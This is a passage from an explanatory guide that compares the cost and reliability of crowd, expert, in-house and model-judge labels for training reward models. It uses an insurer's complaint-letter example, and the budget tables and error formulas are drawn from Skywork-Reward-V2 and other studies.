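Suppose the insurer has 10,000 pairs to label, and 1,000 of them depend on a borderline phrase. Its judge gets 30% of the borderline pairs wrong and 2% of the others, which makes 480 wrong labels. The handlers have time to label 1,000 pairs, and we assume for simplicity that they make no mistakes. About 432 wrong labels remain if they choose pairs at random, compared with 180 if they choose the borderline pairs.

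The insurer can find such pairs by looking for types of letter on which the judge failed its test, verdicts that change when the order of the letters is reversed, and disagreements between judges. The handlers should still spend some of their time on a random sample, in case every judge makes the same mistake.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a more elaborate version of this idea to clean up 40 million preference pairs, which they had collected from public datasets. The first of its two stages ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. People checked a small set of labels thoroughly, and each round then went as follows:

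1. Train a reward model on the labels that language models have produced so far.
2. Test it on the human-checked pairs. For each one, calculate p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice.
3. Fetch the k most similar pairs from the unchecked pool, where k = 8 if p is at most 0.5, and otherwise k = 8(1 − p), rounded up.
4. Have several language models label the fetched pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples, and combine their votes.

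For each pair the reward model gets wrong, the method retrieves eight similar pairs. It retrieves four for a pair the model gets right with 60% confidence, and one for a pair the model gets right with 95% confidence. The insurer could use the same steps to find more letters like those its model misjudges, and show the judge the manager's past rulings on similar phrases.

In the second stage, the researchers processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labellers. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the pairs further. In the end the researchers kept 26 million pairs.

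The tests used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, but adding curated pairs kept improving it. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of the 16 million), beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Experiments on the first round suggest that human checking contributed to the improvement. Human filtering of the new pairs raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with leaving the examples out.

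The benefit of human labels also depended on the information and tools the labellers had. The reward model's score started at 71.0 and rose to 71.4 when labellers saw only the conversation and the two replies. It reached 72.1 when they also had a description of what the user wanted and a guideline for that pair, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult AI assistants. For an insurer's claims handlers, the equivalent would be the claim file and a searchable list of past rulings.

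These scores come from general benchmarks. The language models of the time may also have been weak judges, as the Skywork researchers acknowledge. Newer models might be better at recognising a clear or accurate answer on their own, but they would still lack information about an insurer's private rules.

For such rules, the second stage has the same weakness as Bridgewater's relabelling, because it keeps every label that matches the reward model's ranking. Wrong labels on a rule that the human-checked pairs don't cover can pass both filters. The researchers also reversed discarded pairs and trained on them, which raised the average score of their best model from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing a pair works when the original label was backwards, but not when both replies are unacceptable.

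## Cost, scale and signal quality compared

Reversing a discarded pair costs nothing, while a lawyer's opinion on one pair of letters can cost as much as several hundred labels from a model judge. To compare these sources, the insurer has to work out its total cost per usable label.

### What a usable label costs

cost per usable label = ( w · m/60 · k + a + S/N ) / s

Here w is hourly pay, m is minutes per judgement, k is the number of people who label each item, and a is the cost of checking each item. S is the cost of setting up the project, N is the number of items, and s is the share of labels that pass the checks.

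For crowdworkers, w can be low. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six German speakers on the platform Prolific £9 (about $12) an hour to label TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. With the platform's fee, which added a third, labelling 5,000 comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. But TikTok comments are very short, and the pay covered only about ten seconds per judgement in the main round.

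A complaint with two draft replies might take three minutes to read and judge, which costs 80 cents at $16 an hour including the fee. Having three workers judge each pair raises the cost to $2.40. If the insurer also spends ten cents per pair on test items and $1,200 on a guide for 1,000 pairs, and throws out 15% of the results, each usable label costs $4.35.

Better-qualified generalists cost more. Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with a degree and some experience, or to postgraduates. Higher pay can attract such people, but it may not make a given worker more careful. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) cites research in which raising the pay for a task brought faster answers but not better ones.

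Professionals' pay varies so much that an average would be useless for planning. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers hourly rates advertised up to 4 December 2026, each platform's median fell between $37 and $180 for medicine and nursing, $20 and $141 for law, and $18 and $180 for finance and accounting. Some of the variation is due to platforms hiring in different countries, but among roles open to Americans in law, medicine and finance combined, the highest median was still 12.5 times the lowest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a higher rate for attorneys. At these rates, a lawyer's ten-minute judgement could cost from $3 to $67, plus the platform's margin.

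Two medical and scientific projects were at opposite ends of this range. Geng and colleagues paid licensed physicians $4 for each pair in *ProMedical*. A pair took about 30 minutes, so the physicians earned about $8 an hour, less than Prolific's crowdworkers. At $180 an hour, each pair would cost $90, or $180 with two physicians, before any third opinion. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour. If three experts at that rate spent ten minutes each on an item, it would cost $125. Removing 40% of items, as the researchers did with their knowledge and maths samples, would raise the cost of each usable item to $208.

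Checking and recruitment are easy to leave out of a budget. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, physicians received about ¥11,000 per case for a planned hour of work, half for creating the case and half for two reviews. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), researchers needed four weeks to hire five medical experts on Upwork. They received 117 proposals, tested 19 candidates and interviewed seven. The experts earned $22 to $35 an hour and the whole labelling study cost $1,432, so the researchers' unpaid recruiting time may well have been worth more than that.

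### Prices for model labels

In the study of TikTok comments, GPT-5.2 labelled the same kind of comment for about a tenth of a cent, roughly one eightieth of the human price. Letters are longer, and the insurer's judge also has to process the guideline, some past rulings and each pair in both orders, so five cents per pair seems a cautious estimate.

Models also write rubrics cheaply. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which costs $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a model wrote one for two cents.

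Older cost comparisons are useful mainly as history. In 2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and a model label $0.06. The human figure was based on a list price of $0.11 per 50 words and left out training, expert pay and set-up. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reused the human figure but estimated that a GPT-4o label cost just over $0.01.

In *HRLAIF* (2024), paying three people to judge one pair cost ¥6.3 in total, while using a model to label all 36 pairs from nine replies cost about ¥0.33. The paper gives the human cost of those 36 pairs as ¥150, although 36 times ¥6.3 is ¥227. Depending on which figure is right, human labelling cost roughly 450 or 700 times as much as model labelling, compared with 11 times in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Such ratios depend heavily on which costs the researchers counted.

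### How much each source can supply

Liu and colleagues report that the Skywork project's team of fewer than 20 trained people labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes to label and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so an organisation that has to pay all its labellers should expect a higher cost per pair.

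Specialists are much slower than model graders. The 20 clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* took five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics. In *JHealthBench-L*, a model grader running on a single graphics processor made about 7,300 judgements an hour.

An organisation with enough money can hire many outside workers quickly. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each. However, no platform can supply more of the insurer's own handlers.

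Chen and colleagues estimate that Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million developing its models, including staff, computing, experts' pay and outside vendors. The final training run of the larger model cost less than $450,000, or about 1% of the total. Most of the money went on research and infrastructure that the company can use again. The estimate doesn't list experts' pay separately, so it is little help in estimating the price of labels.

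### What random error costs

A cheap label is no bargain if it is usually wrong, so the insurer also needs to know how much a label contributes to training. Suppose careful judges who know the insurer's standard would choose reply B with probability P. A labeller reports such a judgement correctly with probability p and otherwise reports the opposite. The share of labels for B will then be

½ + (2p − 1)(P − ½)

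Random labelling mistakes pull the share of labels favouring B towards one half. If each label has a 90% chance of being correct, the lean towards B keeps 80% of its size, and at 65% it keeps only 30%. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random label flips shrink the preferences a model learns through DPO in the same way.

A weaker lean is harder to distinguish from chance. With n labels, the observed share typically misses its true value by about 1/(2√n), so halving the miss takes four times as many labels. To make up for a lean that has shrunk by a factor of 2p − 1, the insurer therefore needs 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels. To a first approximation, the value of one label is

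v = (2p − 1)²

| Labeller is right | Value of a label, v | Labels needed to match one at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.01 | 64 |
| 65% | 0.09 | 7.1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.8 |

One label at 90% accuracy is worth about seven at 65%, or eight if the information is calculated exactly in bits. So an expert label is the better buy if it costs up to about seven times as much as a crowd label. If a crowd label costs $1 and an expert label costs $50, a unit of value costs $1/0.09 = $11 from the crowd and $50/0.64 = $78 from the expert. At those prices, the expert is the cheaper source only if the crowd is right less than 56% of the time.

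The figure of seven applies to labels on many pairs, from which a reward model learns a common pattern. It doesn't mean that seven votes on one letter equal an expert's verdict. A majority of seven people who are each right 65% of the time is right 80% of the time, and it takes 17 people to reach 90%. Experts are therefore better value than the formula suggests for gold labels, where each answer has to be correct.

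The crowd's average accuracy can also mislead. Karger and colleagues prove that the number of workers needed per task grows in proportion to 1/q, where q is the average of (2p − 1)² over the crowd and p is each worker's probability of being right. If everyone is right 65% of the time, q is 0.09. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, the average accuracy is still 65%, but q is 0.30, because comparing workers' answers shows which workers are reliable. In this second crowd, a label from an expert who is right 90% of the time is worth only about two crowd labels.

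Experiments suggest that more data can make up for random labelling errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which had been randomly flipped. Performance still improved with more data, much as it did with clean labels, though the researchers suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the pattern becomes clear.

Hakimi and colleagues found the same advantage of volume with real labels. They trained small classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, or on almost 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28. The GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers when the model answered the same two questions as the crowdworkers (whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it was hostile), but not when it answered one overall question. Anyone who speaks German and follows politics could answer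 these questions, so the experiment didn't test a private rule like the insurer's.

### What systematic error costs

The formula for a label's value gives the same result for a worker who is right 10% of the time as for one who is right 90% of the time, so it can't be used to identify a crowd that is reliably wrong. Karger and colleagues therefore assume that workers are right more often than not on average, and say that nothing can correct the answers otherwise.

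If only 30% of crowdworkers who haven't heard of the ban on promises choose the permitted reply in pairs like the burst-pipe letters, the majority in a group of three will choose it 22% of the time, and the majority in a group of 11 only 8% of the time. A reward model trained on many of these workers' individual labels learns to score the forbidden reply 0.85 points higher, since log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85.

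Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. If one pair in ten depends on the ban and the crowd is right on 69% of the others, its overall accuracy is 65%, the same as in the example of random error.

Wrong labels also cost money to undo. If the insurer has 1,000 crowd labels on the ban, about 700 favour the forbidden reply. Suppose it adds labels from handlers who are right 95% of the time and weights every label equally. It would need 444 handler labels to produce a tie, which would cost $2,220 at $5 each, so discarding the crowd's labels on that question is cheaper.

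Even a small bias in the labels matters if it is consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%. In a sample of 100 labels, chance alone typically moves the share by five percentage points, which would hide the shift. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by only half a percentage point, so the reward model learns the shift reliably. It scores the preferred kind of reply only 0.12 points higher, but training the language model to produce higher-scoring replies can make the bias much more visible.

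Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of error in *ABC-Align* (which has nothing to do with the Australian broadcaster's project). They measure how far a training step departs from the step that perfect labels would produce. The expected squared error is

B² + V/N with N model labels only, and U/n with n human labels only.

V and U measure the random variation in the two kinds of label, and B is the model's bias. Adding more model labels shrinks V/N towards zero but does not change B². The formulas treat the human labels as unbiased, so they suit labels from handlers better than labels from an uninformed crowd.

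The best training step uses both kinds. When model labels are very plentiful, the weight on the human labels should be

B² / ( B² + R/n )

where R is the part of the human labels' random variation that the model's labels on the same items can't predict. With R = 1 and 400 human labels, the weight is 14% for a bias of 0.02, 80% for a bias of 0.1 and 99% for a bias of 0.5. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities during training, and their method beat earlier ways of mixing the two kinds of label when human labels were scarce. But the estimate of B is an average over the human-labelled items. If only four of the insurer's 400 pairs concern bereaved customers, a judge that treats them badly will look almost unbiased.

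### The sources side by side

The prices below assume that a crowdworker needs three minutes per pair, a handler five and a lawyer ten, and that a handler's time costs the insurer $60 an hour. The figures for in-house experts, edits, ratings and archives are estimates for the insurer.

| Source | Cost of one more label | Set-up | Volume | Random error | Systematic error | Fit to the standard | After a rule changes |
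|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $0.80 to $3 | Screening, guide, test items | Thousands a week | High | Prefer warmth, length and confidence, and don't know private rules | Good on general quality, fair on simple rules in a guide, poor on the rest | New guide and new labels, within days |
| Outside experts | $3 to $67 | Weeks of recruitment | Hundreds a week | Low on clear questions in their own specialty | Conventions of the profession or a former employer | Best on professional norms, poor on unwritten habits | New briefing, then days or weeks |
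| In-house experts | About $5, plus the work they leave undone | Guideline and calibration rounds | Dozens to hundreds a week | Moderate | Habits that colleagues share | Best on the organisation's rules and habits, sometimes blind to jargon | Hours, once a manager has ruled |
| Edits | About $0.50 after sorting | Logging, privacy, sorting by reason | Limited by the number of letters | High | Faults that staff miss, and facts the model never had | Good on rules that staff enforce, weak on omissions | New edits adapt as soon as staff do, old ones need filtering |
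| Ratings and acceptances | Under $0.01 | Logging and privacy | Large, but few people click | High | Flattery, length and easy cases | Mostly general quality | Old clicks give no reasons, so they are hard to correct |
| Archives | A few cents | Permission, dates of rules, filtering | A fixed stock | Moderate | Old rules and old discrimination | Good on habits, unreliable on current rules | Slowest, since old letters never adapt |
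| Model judges | $0.001 to $0.05 | Gold labels and repeated tests | Thousands an hour | Low | The model's own preferences, repeated on every letter | Good on general quality and explicit rules, poor on habits without examples | Minutes to relabel, after new gold labels |

Cheap sources of preference data tend to have errors that collecting more data can't remove. They also tend to need the most preparation, because somebody has to find those errors before the labels are safe to use.

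Quick updates matter more for an organisation than for the developer of a general chatbot. If a regulator forces the insurer to change its rule on promises, all its old labels on that question may become wrong at once, but a judge can relabel them the same day.

### A mixed budget for the insurer

Liu and colleagues suggest budgeting for each kind of label separately:

total cost = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃

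The three terms are for human labels, for model labels guided by human examples, and for automatic filtering of the remaining data. Their example has a budget of $50,000 and prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided label and $0.01 per filtered pair. They propose spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the other $25,000 on 500,000 guided labels plus filtering of several million pairs. But the guided labels alone would use up the second $25,000, and the filtering would add tens of thousands of dollars to the total.

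However, their agreement figures suggest that guided labels are good value. On subjective preferences, unguided models matched the project's verified human labels 63% of the time. With human curation and similar human-checked examples, this rose to 84%. By the formula for random error, each guided label carries as much information as almost seven unguided ones. People without AI tools reached 76%, so each of their labels carried as much information as about four unguided model labels. The formula ignores systematic disagreement, which was presumably present.

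The insurer needs far fewer labels than Skywork because it isn't building a general-purpose reward model, but each label from its handlers costs ten times as much. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the preference in 1,000 of them depends on a borderline phrase.

| Item | Quantity | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline and calibration rounds | 80 hours | $60 | $4,800 |
| Software for the judge and for logging edits | 100 hours | $80 | $8,000 |
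| Gold labels for testing | 400 pairs | $11 | $4,400 |
| Judge's labels | 10,000 pairs | $0.05 | $500 |
| Handlers' labels on borderline pairs | 1,000 pairs | $5 | $5,000 |
| Random check of the judge's labels | 300 pairs | $5 | $1,500 |
| Lawyer's labels on legal content | 200 pairs | $23.50 | $4,700 |
| Crowd labels on clarity and warmth | 500 usable pairs | $2.82 | $1,410 |
| Edits, sorted and checked | 1,500 usable pairs | $0.52 | $780 |
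| Total | | | $31,090 |

A gold label costs $11 because two handlers judge each pair and a manager settles the one in five on which they disagree. The lawyer earns $141 an hour. A model sorts each edit for one cent, a handler spends a minute on one in every four, and half of the edits are kept.

The first three items, which come before any training label, take 55% of the money. The judge supplies the most labels for less than 2% of it. The plan also uses about 270 hours of handlers' and managers' time, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person, which may be harder to find than the $31,000.

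To see whether the handlers' labels are worth $5,000, we can assume that the handlers also make mistakes, and that each is right on 95% of both borderline and other pairs. The judge is the same as before, right on 70% of borderline pairs and 98% of the others. The crowdworkers still don't know about the ban, so each is right on 30% of borderline pairs and 69% of the others.

| Who labels the 10,000 pairs | Cost of labels | Wrong labels | Wrong on borderline pairs |
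|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowdworkers per pair | $28,200 | About 2,850 | About 780 |
| Judge only | $500 | 480 | 300 |
| One handler per pair | $50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Judge, with handlers on the 1,000 borderline pairs | $5,500 | 230 | 50 |
| Judge, with handlers on 1,000 random pairs | $5,500 | About 480 | About 275 |

The mixed plan would produce less than half as many wrong labels as the handlers alone, at about a ninth of the price. Its labels are more accurate because the judge makes fewer mistakes than a tired person on easy pairs, while the handlers know how the insurer treats difficult phrases. The crowd's errors on easy pairs would partly average out in training, but its errors on borderline pairs would not.

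### What would change the budget

The plan works only if the insurer can find the borderline pairs, so the search is worth paying for. If handlers label 1,000 randomly chosen pairs instead, they correct a few of the judge's mistakes and add about as many of their own, so the $5,000 buys almost no improvement in the labels.

The judge's accuracy on borderline pairs matters nearly as much. When the judge is 70% accurate, the handlers remove 250 wrong labels at $20 each. If better examples of past rulings raised its accuracy to 90%, the handlers would remove only 50, at $100 each, and the insurer could send them fewer pairs. If its accuracy fell to 50%, the handlers would be even better value, at about $11 per correction.

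With fewer pairs, the judge may not be worth building. Its software costs $8,000, and each label it supplies saves $4.95 compared with a handler's. It pays for itself only after about 1,600 pairs, or more if the insurer counts the cost of the extra gold labels needed to test it. A small team that needs 500 pairs would spend less by having its handlers label them.

The hourly rate for outside experts can change the total considerably. At $400 an hour, the lawyer's 200 labels would cost $13,300 instead of $4,700, so the insurer might ask her to correct a list of legal criteria rather than provide labels. At $20 an hour, the lowest advertised median, the labels would cost under $700, but the insurer would have to check whether the labeller knew its country's insurance law.

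The more often the rules change, the more money the judge saves. After a new ruling on promises, the insurer might hold 16 hours of meetings ($960), replace 100 gold labels ($1,100), have handlers relabel the borderline pairs ($5,000) and run the judge again ($500). Each change would cost about $7,600, compared with $50,000 if handlers had to relabel everything.

None of these sums includes the cost of a mistake. A clumsy greeting and a forbidden promise each count as one wrong label, but the promise could oblige the insurer to pay for a kitchen. If avoiding one such promise saves $5,000, the handlers' work on borderline pairs pays for itself once it prevents one. The insurer should therefore budget separately for each criterion and spend most on those where a systematic error would be expensive.
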